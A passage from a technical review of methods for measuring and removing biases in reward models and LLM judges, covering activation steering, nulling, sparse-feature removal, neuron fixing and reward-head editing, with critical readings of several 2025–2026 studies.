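Activation length still has side effects. When Aparin and Gaintseva steered strongly and restored activations to their original length, the models became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Making the activations 20% longer reduced perplexity, a measure of this prediction error, by a factor of about 1.8 and barely changed how well the steering worked. A reward model doesn't write text, and the normalisation just before the reward head removes any change in length. At earlier layers, however, a longer activation makes everything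 later layers add to it relatively smaller, which could change the score for reasons unrelated to the concept.

### Controls

Adding any large vector may change the score, so researchers usually repeat the test with random vectors of the same length. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, plots its steering curves against the average of ten random vectors. On a Gemma model, the effect of steering towards critical roles was clearly different from that of the random vectors at a dose of 1,000 and was largest at 2,000.

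Random directions are a weak control near the reward head. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and w is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A concept direction with a cosine of only 0.1 would be about six standard deviations above zero, and almost any systematic difference between two sets of texts could produce a cosine that large.

Directions for other concepts are a stricter test than random ones. When Xu and colleagues steered a judge with the direction for a different bias, the scores moved 40% to 50% as far as with the matching direction, and 2.8 to 4.5 times as far as with a random one. Much of the effect was therefore not specific to the bias under test, which a comparison with random directions alone would not have shown.

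Steering in the opposite direction helps to remove general damage. In their simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that small doses increase prediction error in proportion to α², so equal doses in either direction do about the same harm. If the same is true of a reward model's score, the harm cancels in

(r(α) − r(−α)) / 2α

This check always succeeds at a linear head, because −v has exactly the opposite slope. A stricter check uses a separate direction for the opposite concept, built from pairs such as "I'm certain the answer is Canberra" and "The answer is Canberra." If a reward model penalises doubt itself, hedging and confidence should have slopes of opposite sign. If the signs are the same, as in Nadaf's results for Skywork, the two directions may share something else, such as the extra words.

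A concept direction may also contain a difference in quality. One can estimate a quality direction q from correct and wrong answers of similar length and style, and remove it from v:

v′ = v − (v·q / q·q) · q

In the earlier example with w = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, −0.2), if q is (1, 0), then v′ is (0, −0.2) and the slope changes from 1.0 to −0.2, so the apparent preference for the concept was a preference for quality. This correction can remove too much if q comes from responses that the reward model itself scored high and low, because q will then include the preferences being tested. In the extreme case where q is w, every slope becomes zero.

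### Activations that no text produces

Large doses make language models write nonsense. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the intended trait first strengthened and then weakened as the dose rose, while the coherence of the answers fell steadily towards zero. This kind of failure isn't visible in a reward model's output, which is still an ordinary-looking number even when the model's activations are unlike any it has processed before.

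Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how this happens with a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle even though each coordinate is natural on its own. They also found that three common kinds of intervention, including one based on differences of means, produced activations outside the natural distribution in real models.

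They distinguish harmless changes from pernicious ones. A change is harmless if it has no effect on later computation, such as moving a hidden state perpendicular to w just before a linear reward head. It can be pernicious if it activates pathways that natural text leaves unused. The output may then change as the researcher expected, but for a reason that never applies to real responses.

Nadaf's library includes a check for such cases, designed for a related method that swaps activations between responses. It measures the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an activation lies from the natural average, scaled by how much natural activations vary in each direction. The library flags distances above 2. This threshold looks far too low for a whole activation, because normally distributed vectors with 4,096 entries have a typical distance of √4096 = 64. A safer check would compute the distance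 for natural responses not used to estimate the distribution, and flag steered activations that lie further out than nearly all of them. Nadaf also labels a distant activation harmless or pernicious by how much it changes the score, but a real preference can change the score a lot too.

Researchers can also limit the dose by checking whether the model still works. Xu and colleagues accepted only doses at which at least 93% of the judge's outputs were valid and steering preserved the ranking of responses at least as well as a comparable text edit did. From these, they used the dose with the largest effect, so their finding that steering moved scores more than text edits did shows how far steering can push a judge but doesn't measure the judge's bias on real text. For a reward model steered at an earlier layer, one could add the same dose to both responses in pairs with a known better answer,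 and stop increasing it when accuracy starts to fall.

Doses beyond that point can reverse a result. In one of Pinto's tests, the effect of steering an agent was 0.995 at a dose of 30 and −0.005 at 43, where the output had collapsed. The fitted curve put the midpoint at 37, which implied that the agent needed 20 more units than the chat model. The midpoint read directly from the data implied that it needed 4 fewer. Pinto excluded the case.

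## Steering results for six concepts, set beside text edits

Nadaf measured dose-response slopes for six concepts on two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1. Every concept direction had length 1, and the doses ran from −2 to 2. The table gives each direction's cosine similarity with the reward head and the change in reward per unit of dose.

| Concept | Skywork: cosine | Skywork: slope | ArmoRM: cosine | ArmoRM: slope |
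|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 | 0.074 | +0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 | 0.080 | +0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | +0.825 | 0.047 | +0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 | 0.062 | +0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 | 0.080 | +0.0063 |

Read literally, the Skywork slopes mean that the model rewards agreement most, then verbosity, and rewards confidence and hedging about equally, which is odd for two opposing traits. Nadaf's text edits on the same model had effects in the opposite direction for agreement, verbosity and confidence.

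The slopes add little information beyond the cosines. On Skywork, each slope is between 2.82 and 2.95 times its cosine, as expected when steering just before the reward head. Each slope is therefore best read as a measure of how closely its concept's direction aligns with the reward head.

### Putting the two models on one scale

ArmoRM's slopes are all less than 1% as large as Skywork's. Nadaf concludes from this and from the small cosines that ArmoRM's reward does not align cleanly with any single concept. But ArmoRM's scores vary much less in general. In pairs that test helpfulness, the better and worse responses differ by an average of 6.4 points on Skywork and 0.08 on ArmoRM.

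Dividing the slopes by these gaps removes most of the difference between the two models. One unit of the helpfulness direction changes the reward by 13% of a typical gap on Skywork and 10% on ArmoRM. The figures are 11% and 8% for hedging, and 12% and 8% for confidence. Agreement differs more, at 16% and 4%, and verbosity changes sign, from +14% on Skywork to −4% on ArmoRM. The conversion is rough, because a step of length 1 may be large compared with one model's natural activations and small compared with the other's.

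ArmoRM's cosines are also harder to interpret. The model scores a response on 19 objectives and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt, so it has no single reward head. Nadaf instead uses the plain average of the 19 weight vectors, which may not match the weighting on any prompt. The ratio of slope to cosine varies from 0.046 to 0.102 across concepts, so the average is a poor substitute for the weighting the model applies to the prompts tested.

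### Why confidence and hedging can both raise the score

Confidence and hedging should have slopes of opposite sign, but on Skywork they are +0.766 and +0.711. Because the slope is linear in the direction, adding one unit of confidence and removing one unit of hedging would raise the score by 0.766 − 0.711 = 0.055 points, or about 7% of the effect of adding confidence alone. On ArmoRM, the two slopes are equal to four decimal places, so the change would be zero.

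Most of the two directions' effect on the score must therefore come from something they have in common. Quality is a likely candidate. Nadaf says the directions come from contrastive preference pairs, each with a positive and a negative example of the concept, but does not print the texts. If the positive examples were also better written, more complete or longer, all six directions would contain some of that difference and raise the reward.

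Another result in the paper fits this explanation. Nadaf computed directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, again by subtracting the worse response's activations from the better one's. On Skywork, the cosines between these directions ranged from 0.53 to 0.92, so all four seem to mostly reflect a general difference between better and worse responses.

One crude correction is to subtract the average of all six concept directions from each. The published slopes average 0.844, so the correction leaves +0.16 for agreement, +0.07 for verbosity, −0.08 for confidence and −0.13 for hedging. Confidence and hedging still have the same sign, so this correction does not separate them. It also assumes that the average contains only unwanted differences, although one of the six concepts is helpfulness, which a reward model should reward.

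### Text probes on the same models

The library also includes text edits, which Nadaf calls probes. Each probe is a pair of responses to the same prompt:

- For length, the second response has the same content as the first but is three to four times as long.
- For confidence, one response is hedged and the other has the same content in an authoritative tone.
- For sycophancy, one response corrects a false claim by the user and the other agrees with it in flattering terms.

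Nadaf summarises the results with Cohen's d, the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A positive d means the reward model favours the longer, more confident or more flattering response. The next table lists these figures beside the slopes. For hedging, the table uses the confidence probe with the sign reversed.

| Concept direction | Text probe | Skywork: slope | Skywork: d | ArmoRM: slope | ArmoRM: d |
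|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Length (3 pairs) | +0.911 | −1.13 | −0.0032 | −0.02 |
| Confidence | Confidence (2 pairs) | +0.766 | −2.08 | +0.0063 | +2.40 |
| Hedging | Confidence, reversed | +0.711 | +2.08 | +0.0063 | −2.40 |
| Agreement | Sycophancy (2 pairs) | +1.002 | −5.82 | +0.0034 | −11.92 |

Steering and text edits disagree on verbosity, confidence and agreement for Skywork, and on hedging and agreement for ArmoRM. Some disagreement was unavoidable because confidence and hedging have slopes of the same sign on both models, but a single probe can favour only one of them.

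The large values of d don't show how much the score changed. If a flattering answer scored 5 points lower in one pair and 7 points lower in the other, the average drop would be 6, the standard deviation 1 and d would be −6. Drops of 0.05 and 0.07 points would also give −6. A large d from two pairs means only that the two differences were similar. A reward model whose scores moved up or down at random would lower the scores of both confident answers one time in four, and the figure for length could occur even if one of the three longer responses had scored higher. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs for each attribute and describes the supplied probes as diagnostic rather than statistical.

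Larger text-edit studies don't settle the signs either. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, including a Llama-3.1-8B trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork data, which is apparently the same model. On average, the four favoured longer rewrites and showed no strong preference for or against agreeable answers. The length result agrees with the verbosity slope but not with the length probe. The Llama model may differ from this average.

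The closest evidence on hedging is the penalty that Fein and colleagues found in later Skywork models. If the older model also penalizes hedging, its positive slope for confidence has the right sign, but its slope for hedging and its result on the confidence probe have the wrong sign.

### What could explain the disagreement

These results are only weak evidence that steering and text edits measure different things. Steering this close to the reward head mostly reproduces the score gap between the contrast texts used to compute the direction. Unless the final normalisation reversed the sign, the confident texts in that set had the higher average score. The confident texts in the probes scored lower, so the conflict is probably between two small sets of texts rather than between the two methods. Scoring the contrast texts directly would test this.

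For agreement, Nadaf suggests that both results are right because Skywork rewards substantive agreement when the user is correct and penalises flattery. This is plausible, since the sycophancy probe uses only false claims. But this explanation would not account for the results for confidence or length, where the direction and the probe are supposed to represent the same attribute.

| Possible explanation | How to test it | Result that would support it |
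|---|---|---|
| The contrast texts and the probes differ in content | Score the texts behind each direction | The texts with the concept score higher, even where the probes show the opposite |
| Two or three probes are too few | Repeat with at least 30 pairs | The sign changes, or the confidence interval includes zero |
| The directions share a difference in quality | Rebuild them from texts of equal quality and length | Confidence and hedging get slopes of opposite sign |
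| The model rewards agreement only when the user is right | Build separate agreement directions for correct and incorrect users | The slope is positive for correct users and negative for incorrect ones |

The first two tests need only forward passes through the reward model and could be run in an afternoon. Repeating the steering at earlier layers would also help. If the reward model scored the confident contrast texts higher but steering towards confidence at layer 16 lowered the score, the two methods would really disagree, because the choice of texts could not explain the difference.

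### Contribution and cause

The cosine between a concept and the reward head is measured without changing the model. Nadaf found that such measurements can differ greatly from the results of interventions. The study compared the two methods on the model's 64 main components, one attention block and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each of the 32 layers. Attention blocks move information between tokens, while MLPs process each token separately.

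Every component adds a vector to the residual stream, and multiplying that vector by w gives the component's direct contribution to the score. Nadaf calls this attribution. The alternative, activation patching, replaces one component's output on the better response with its output on the worse response and measures how far the score changes. If attribution were a good guide to causes, the components with large contributions would also have large patching effects.

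Components with larger contributions did not tend to have larger patching effects. On Skywork, the rank correlation between the sizes of the two was −0.445 for a helpfulness pair, −0.255 for a correctness pair and −0.067 for a safety pair, an average of −0.256. The average on ArmoRM was −0.027. In the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions, of 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, while the largest patching effects came from the first layers, with 30.31 points for the first MLP and 11.53 for the second.

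Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses. A patching effect of 30 points is almost five times the average gap between a better and a worse response on helpfulness, so replacing the first MLP's output probably disrupts the processing of the whole text instead of removing one preference.

The near-zero effects of the late MLPs are also suspicious, and may be an artifact of the patching procedure. The procedure copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter response. When the worse response is shorter, the last token of the better response keeps its original activation. The score is read from that token alone, so patching the last MLP would have no effect, whatever the MLP contributes. Nadaf instead attributes the near-zero effects to redundancy, with other paths compensating for the replaced component, but no layer follows the last MLP to compensate for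 it.

The correlations are therefore poor evidence about which components matter, but they show that two reasonable measures of importance can disagree almost completely. The same caution applies to concept directions from earlier layers. A direction at layer 10 passes through 22 more layers before it reaches the head, so its cosine with w may be a poor predictor of its effect on the score.

### Steering prompted judges

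There is more evidence on steering for prompted judges than for reward models. Xu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B grade answers from 1 to 10 and compared text edits with steering. The table shows how much each changed the scores, measured by Wasserstein distance, the average amount scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. For the stronger text edits, they searched for the wording that changed scores most while preserving the ranking of answers as well as steering did.

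| Cue | Standard text edit | Stronger text edit | Steering | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note that most reviewers disliked the answer | 1.66 | 2.18 | 3.43 | 0.31 |
| Missing citations | 0.78 | 1.05 | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| Terser wording | 0.61 | 0.91 | 1.46 | 0.19 |
| Note that the answer was carefully revised | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.14 |

Steering moved the scores about 55% further than the stronger text edits and more than twice as far as the standard ones. Unlike in the Skywork results, steering and text edits moved the scores the same way. This agreement partly follows from the method, because the steering directions came from pairs selected for already showing the bias. The same selection may explain why the direction for one bias also worked fairly well for another. Every direction for an unfavourable cue came from answers whose scores had fallen, so all of them would include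 whatever generally accompanies a low score.

The judge's response to length was also asymmetric. When Xu and colleagues made answers slightly wordier, the average score rose from 5.84 to 6.00. When they made answers terser, it fell to 5.24, a change almost four times as large. A straight dose-response line would predict equal changes in both directions for equal doses, so researchers can't reliably infer what happens when a policy writes longer answers from the effect of shortening them.

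These directions also had length 1, and the terseness direction had its strongest effect at a dose of 53 in the last layer. At layer 18, a dose of 8.5 had about three quarters of that effect. Nadaf used a model of the same size and architecture, but used doses no higher than 2 in the last layer. If the two models' activations are of similar size, the straight lines on Skywork cover only a small part of the range over which a response might vary.

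Activation steering is sometimes the weaker intervention. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built AxBench, a benchmark for making language models write about a given concept, and used it to compare methods on two Gemma 2 models. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. However, AxBench scores methods on producing good text that contains the concept, which is a different task from shifting a judge's score.

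Judges pose a further complication because they give their verdicts as words, letters or digits. Suppose the answer options are A for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected", and a researcher computes a direction that makes the model choose A. The direction might represent the idea of taboo, the letter A or the first row of the list. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) separates these possibilities by relabelling the options while keeping the direction, layer, token position and dose the same. The paper also reports that multiple-choice scores and freely written answers can lead to different conclusions about the same intervention.

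*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports two interventions on a judge model that worked across domains but had no effect when the answer format changed. On Gemma-3-12B, directions computed from differences of means raised the judge's score on tasks from other domains, while random directions of the same length lowered it in all 20 runs. In a related test, a trained intervention was about 50 times as effective as a random one across domains. A bias direction found with grades from 1 to 10 may therefore fail when the same judge chooses between A and B. Reward models avoid this problem because they always output a single number from the same head.

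### Benchmarks for concept effects

A fairer comparison of activation methods and text edits needs an independent measure of how much a concept affects a model. For text classifiers, *CEBaB* (2022) provided one with a collection of restaurant reviews in which people changed one aspect at a time, such as the opinion of the food from negative to positive. The original 2,299 reviews grew to 15,089 texts, according to *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), and five crowdworkers rated each text from one to five stars. The change in a classifier's output between a review and its human edit serves as the true effect, and a method scores well if its estimate is close to that change.

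In the original tests, a simple baseline that estimated the effect of a change by sampling another review with the desired opinion did best. INLP, which removes a concept from a model's activations by repeated projection, was one of the few competitive alternatives.

Activation methods can also get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong, or the reverse. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) replaces simple removal with an intervention that sets the concept to a particular value. This improved the direction of the estimated effects but not their size for LEACE, a removal method, and the size but not the direction for INLP. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) similarly changes the concept in a review's representation and compares the result with the representation of the human-edited review. Errors in size matter for a reward model too,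 because training depends on the size of score differences.

*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) compared text edits by language models, and methods that search for a similar existing text, with the human edits in CEBaB. The language models' edits came closer. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of reference and found that the search methods came closer.

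Toker and colleagues wrote down a causal model of how the concepts influence one another, instead of asking people to edit texts. In their data on job applications, for example, gender affects education and work experience, which affect the hiring label. GPT-4o wrote each text from a set of concept values, a fictional author and a template taken from real writing. To create a counterfactual, the researchers changed one concept, recalculated every concept that depends on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same author and template.

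The table shows how well three methods estimated the effects of such changes on a classifier that predicts disease from people's posts about their symptoms. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identified which of two changes had the larger effect on a predicted class.

| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the text with a language model | 0.67 | 36% |
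| Erase the concept from the activations (LEACE) | 0.65 | 46% |
| Find a similar text with the changed concept | 0.36 | 75% |

Text edits and erasure both performed poorly, and neither ordered the effects better than guessing. Matching worked best when the researchers measured similarity with a model they trained on the same task. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they edit short reviews much as people do, and resembling a human edit raised their scores. Their own reference also includes the indirect effects of a change, which an editor may leave out.

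None of these benchmarks includes a reward model, and the activation methods mostly erase or replace concepts instead of adding them at graded strengths. But the reversal between CEBaB and *LIBERTy* matters for any test of length bias. A researcher can pad a finished answer, which resembles a CEBaB edit, or have the policy answer the same question again at greater length, which is closer to *LIBERTy* because the content may change along with the length. A policy in training writes new answers, so the second comparison is closer to what the reward model will score.

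## Removing a concept from a reward model's activations

Adding a hedging direction to a reward model's activations shows how the model would score an answer with more of whatever the direction represents, but not whether the model's response to hedging ever determines which of two real answers scores higher. To test that, a researcher can null the direction, meaning remove it from the activations, and see which comparisons change.

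Let p be a concept direction of length 1. The product p·h is how far an activation h extends along it, and nulling subtracts that part:

h_null = h − α(p·h)p

At strength α = 1 nothing remains along p, and at α = 0.5 half remains. With a linear reward head, the new score is

r(h_null) = r(h) − α(p·h)(w·p)

Steering just before a linear head adds the same amount to every score, so it can never change which response wins. Nulling changes each score in proportion to p·h. For two responses to the same prompt, the first one's lead over the second changes by

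−α · (w·p) · (p·h₁ − p·h₂)

The factor w·p is the slope that steering measures. The last factor is the distance between the two real texts along the direction. Suppose the slope for hedging is −0.5 points per unit and a hedged answer lies 4 units further along the direction than a plain one. Hedging then lowers the score by 2 points, and nulling removes that penalty. If none of the candidate answers hedge, the slope is still −0.5, but nulling makes almost no difference.

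Changing the reward head to w − α(w·p)p gives exactly the same scores, which is how BiasReducer works.

### Nulling length, hedging and position

Fein and colleagues nulled difference-of-means directions in the last token's activations, just before the reward head, in the five reward models from their behavioural tests. For length, they subtracted the average activation of concise correct solutions from that of verbose ones. For hedging, they used the "I'm not entirely sure" template. The table shows results, before and after nulling, on questions they had not used to build the directions.

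| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct solution | Accuracy, verbose correct solution | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 points |
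| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 points |

Removing length from the activations closed most of the gap between concise and verbose solutions in every model except Skywork-Llama-8B, where the change was not statistically significant. DeBERTa ended slightly below chance on both kinds of solution.

The hedging result is partly arithmetic, because removing the average difference between hedged and plain texts makes their average scores equal at a linear head, and the test answers used the same template. The preferences that remain are more informative. On academic questions, Skywork-Llama-8B originally scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one for 99.7% of the questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it got wrong. After nulling, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%. A roughly constant penalty on hedging had masked a sensible preference for it where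 the model was unreliable. The pattern has exceptions, such as mathematics, where Skywork-Qwen-8B still favoured the plain version 60.8% of the time on questions it got wrong.

The hedging direction also affected scores for text that did not use the template. On RewardBench 2, nulling it changed a reward model's preferred response in 257 cases. GPT-5.1, without being told which response was which, rated the newly preferred responses as more uncertain than the originally preferred ones (3.29 compared with 2.40 out of 10).

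Nulling the length direction reduced DeBERTa's correlation between length and reward on the same benchmark from 0.611 to 0.067. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had penalised verbose solutions, nulling raised the correlation from 0.369 to 0.441, so someone looking only at the correlation would conclude that it had made this model more biased.

For position, Fein and colleagues nulled a set of directions for the four places in a multiple-choice list. On mathematics, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four places fell from 27.7 points to 4.3. For Skywork-Llama-8B it stayed about the same (7.6 and 7.7).

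Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before nulling and after nulling hedging. It was 69.3% after nulling length alone, position alone or all three together. Fein and colleagues tested only whether the loss was smaller than five points, which is about the gap between first and fifth place on the benchmark's leaderboard. The largest loss for a newer model from nulling any one of these directions was 1.9 points, for length in AllenAI-Llama-8B.

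Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the score differences. In one of the Skywork models, nulling hedging cut the average gap between better and worse responses from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. In policy training, this has roughly the same effect as raising the KL coefficient β fourfold. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the scale of the scores before and after any correction.

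### A dose-response curve for removal

Fein and colleagues varied the strength of nulling in one experiment, which tested stated confidence. They nulled a direction for each confidence level at three strengths, then recomputed the correlation between the level a reward model preferred and whether it got the question right.

| Reward model | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
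| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation doubles and then falls sharply as α increases. The 95% intervals are no wider than ±0.009, so noise can't explain the drop. The formula can, because nulling multiplies the part of the activation along p by (1 − α). At α = 1.5 that factor is −0.5, so a preference for high confidence becomes a preference for low confidence, half as strong.

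Suppose a reward model gives "high" 3 points more than "low" on every question. It adds 1 point to that lead on questions it gets right and subtracts 1 on questions it gets wrong. Nulling acts only on the 3 points:

| Strength | Lead of "high" on questions it gets right | Lead of "high" on questions it gets wrong | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 − 1 = 2 | High on both |
| 0.5 | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | High on both |
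| 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | High when right, low when wrong |
| 1.5 | −1.5 + 1 = −0.5 | −1.5 − 1 = −2.5 | Low on both |

The preferred level tracks correctness only when the constant preference is close to zero. The score changes linearly throughout, but the curve bends because the correlation depends on which level is preferred. A bend in a measure like this therefore isn't evidence that the reward model represents confidence non-linearly.

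In the two Llama-based models, the correlation was highest at strength 0.5, and at strength 1 it was well below its starting value. Fein and colleagues suggest that the direction in these models also carries information about whether the answer is right, which full removal destroys. With only four strengths tested, the best value for Skywork-Qwen-8B could lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5.

### Why agreement resists removal

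For agreement, Fein and colleagues contrasted answers that matched the user's suggestion with answers that did not. The next table shows their results averaged over four sets of questions, with each set weighted equally.

| Reward model | Gives in to a wrong suggestion on a question it had right | Accepts a correct suggestion on a question it had wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
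| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |

Nulling reduced helpful agreement more than harmful agreement in all five models. The worst case was AllenAI-Llama-8B on mathematics, where agreement with correct suggestions fell from 96.3% to 27.6% and agreement with wrong ones rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

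The direction represents a match between the answer and the user's suggestion, whether or not the suggestion is right, so removing it takes the same kind of bonus away from correct and incorrect matches. A developer wants to penalise a match only when the user is wrong. No single direction for agreement can express this, because it depends on both whether the answer matches and whether the suggestion is right. A separate direction for agreement with wrong users might, if the model had one. Fein and colleagues looked for one by training a linear classifier on the final activations to distinguish agreement with wrong users from agreement with right ones. They measured its success by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. The AUC ranged from 0.49, about chance, to 0.77 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, which also distinguished best between right and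 wrong suggestions in the behavioural tests.

Nulling did not remove the influence of suggestions either. A reward model that ignored them would score zero in both columns.

### Low-complexity and high-complexity biases

Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and position low-complexity biases, because removing linear directions reduces them. They call agreement and sensitivity to particular models' writing styles high-complexity. To support this division independently, they trained linear classifiers to detect each attribute, removed the direction each classifier used, and trained again. If an attribute lies along one direction, the classifier's AUC should start near 1 and fall to about 0.5 after the removal.

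| Attribute | AUC before removal | AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Position | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Agreement with wrong or right users | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.53 |
| Model style | 0.66 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.62 |

Hedging fits the description well, but the two groups overlap. Position was harder to detect in Skywork-Llama-8B (0.64) than style was in any model. After one removal, style was about as hard to detect as length.

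The comparison is also uneven, because for length the classifier only has to separate long answers from short ones, while for agreement it has to separate harmful agreement from helpful agreement, which is much harder. The equivalent test for length would separate useless extra words from useful ones. Length is easy to remove in school mathematics partly because extra words add so little there, and on open questions it might be as hard to remove as agreement. Fein and colleagues present the split as a description of which biases a linear correction works on, and it is safest to read it that way, for a given reward model and kind of prompt.

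### Removing sparse features

A researcher can also intervene earlier in the model, on smaller parts of the activation. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each layer's dictionary had 131,072 features, with a few dozen active at a time. One feature in layer 3 responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

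They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown formatting and plain versions in the same words. They then picked the ten features whose activity rose most consistently with formatting. Whenever the reward model scored a response, they set those features to zero and rebuilt the activation from the remaining features.

The test was RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles. The incorrect answer has the fancier formatting in Hard pairs, the correct answer has it in Easy pairs, and both have the same formatting in Normal pairs. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard pairs, fell by 5.1 on Easy pairs and fell by 1.0 on Normal pairs. Removing a preference for formatting should have roughly this effect, but most of the preference remained, since the average gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank only from about 42 points to 30.

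Sun and colleagues found the formatting features mostly in layers 1 to 3. They searched only layers 0 to 9, because the autoencoders, trained on the base language model, reconstructed the reward model's later activations poorly. Even in these early layers, reconstruction alone typically changed the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points. Reconstructing the activations without removing any features would therefore be a useful control.

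Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler method, subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations at each layer. Overall accuracy dropped to between 47.6% and 59.5%, and they conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features. The comparison doesn't support this, because the simpler method is steering with a dose of −1 rather than nulling. It subtracts the same amount from plain and formatted answers, and the subtractions accumulate because the residual stream carries each one into the next layer. On one Skywork model, Easy accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% while Hard accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5%, so the preference for formatting had reversed. Fein and colleagues removed directions without using sparse features and lost little accuracy, although they worked at the last layer and on other attributes.

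The ten features that Sun and colleagues found in Skywork transferred only partly to the Tulu 3 reward model. Removing them raised Tulu 3's Hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% but lowered its Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%. Removing features chosen on Tulu 3 itself had hardly changed Normal accuracy.

### Fixing individual neurons

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) changes the values of individual neurons, the single numbers that a layer computes internally. Its method, CIRM, finds neurons whose activity at the last token correlates with one of five attributes: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. It then sets each of these neurons to its median value, using the same value for every response. In the middle of a model, the median is safer than zero because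 later layers may rarely receive a zero there.

Shinoda and colleagues used 500 examples from RewardBench to choose how many neurons to fix. They fixed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a small Gemma-based reward model, and 0.085% in FsfairX. On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, GRM's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, and FsfairX's fell from 49.8% to 49.0%.

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that CIRM avoids the usual trade-off, in which a correction for length helps when the better answer is short and hurts when it is long. For FsfairX, this is mainly because CIRM has so little effect. Without correction, FsfairX was right on RewardBench 95.1% of the time when the better answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. CIRM changed both figures by about 0.1 percentage points. Subtracting 0.001 from the reward for each character changed them to 93.5% and 85.1%.

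Choosing neurons by correlation may be part of the problem. A neuron can track length without affecting the score, and other neurons can carry the same information after CIRM has fixed the chosen ones. Most of the neurons CIRM identified were in early layers, where Sun and colleagues also found formatting features.

### Editing the reward head against several directions

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from BiasReducer, removes several directions from the reward head at once. It also introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a "hacked" one that has a particular flaw. About two thirds of the pairs concern law and compliance, with flaws such as invented court cases or a missing part of a legal test.

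For each reward model, they chose the three or four legal flaws it handled worst. For each flaw, they took the training pairs in which the model preferred the hacked response and averaged the difference in final hidden states. These averages span a subspace with as many dimensions as there are distinct directions. If P is the projection onto that subspace, the new reward head is

w′ = w − αPw

HARVE's summary reports average gains of 21.1 percentage points on the targeted flaws and 2.4 on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, but its results for individual models average about 24 and 5 points, respectively. Accuracy on the other flaws fell slightly in three of the eight models. HARVE raised FsfairX's score on Hard pairs by 3.9 points, whereas CIRM had slightly lowered it.

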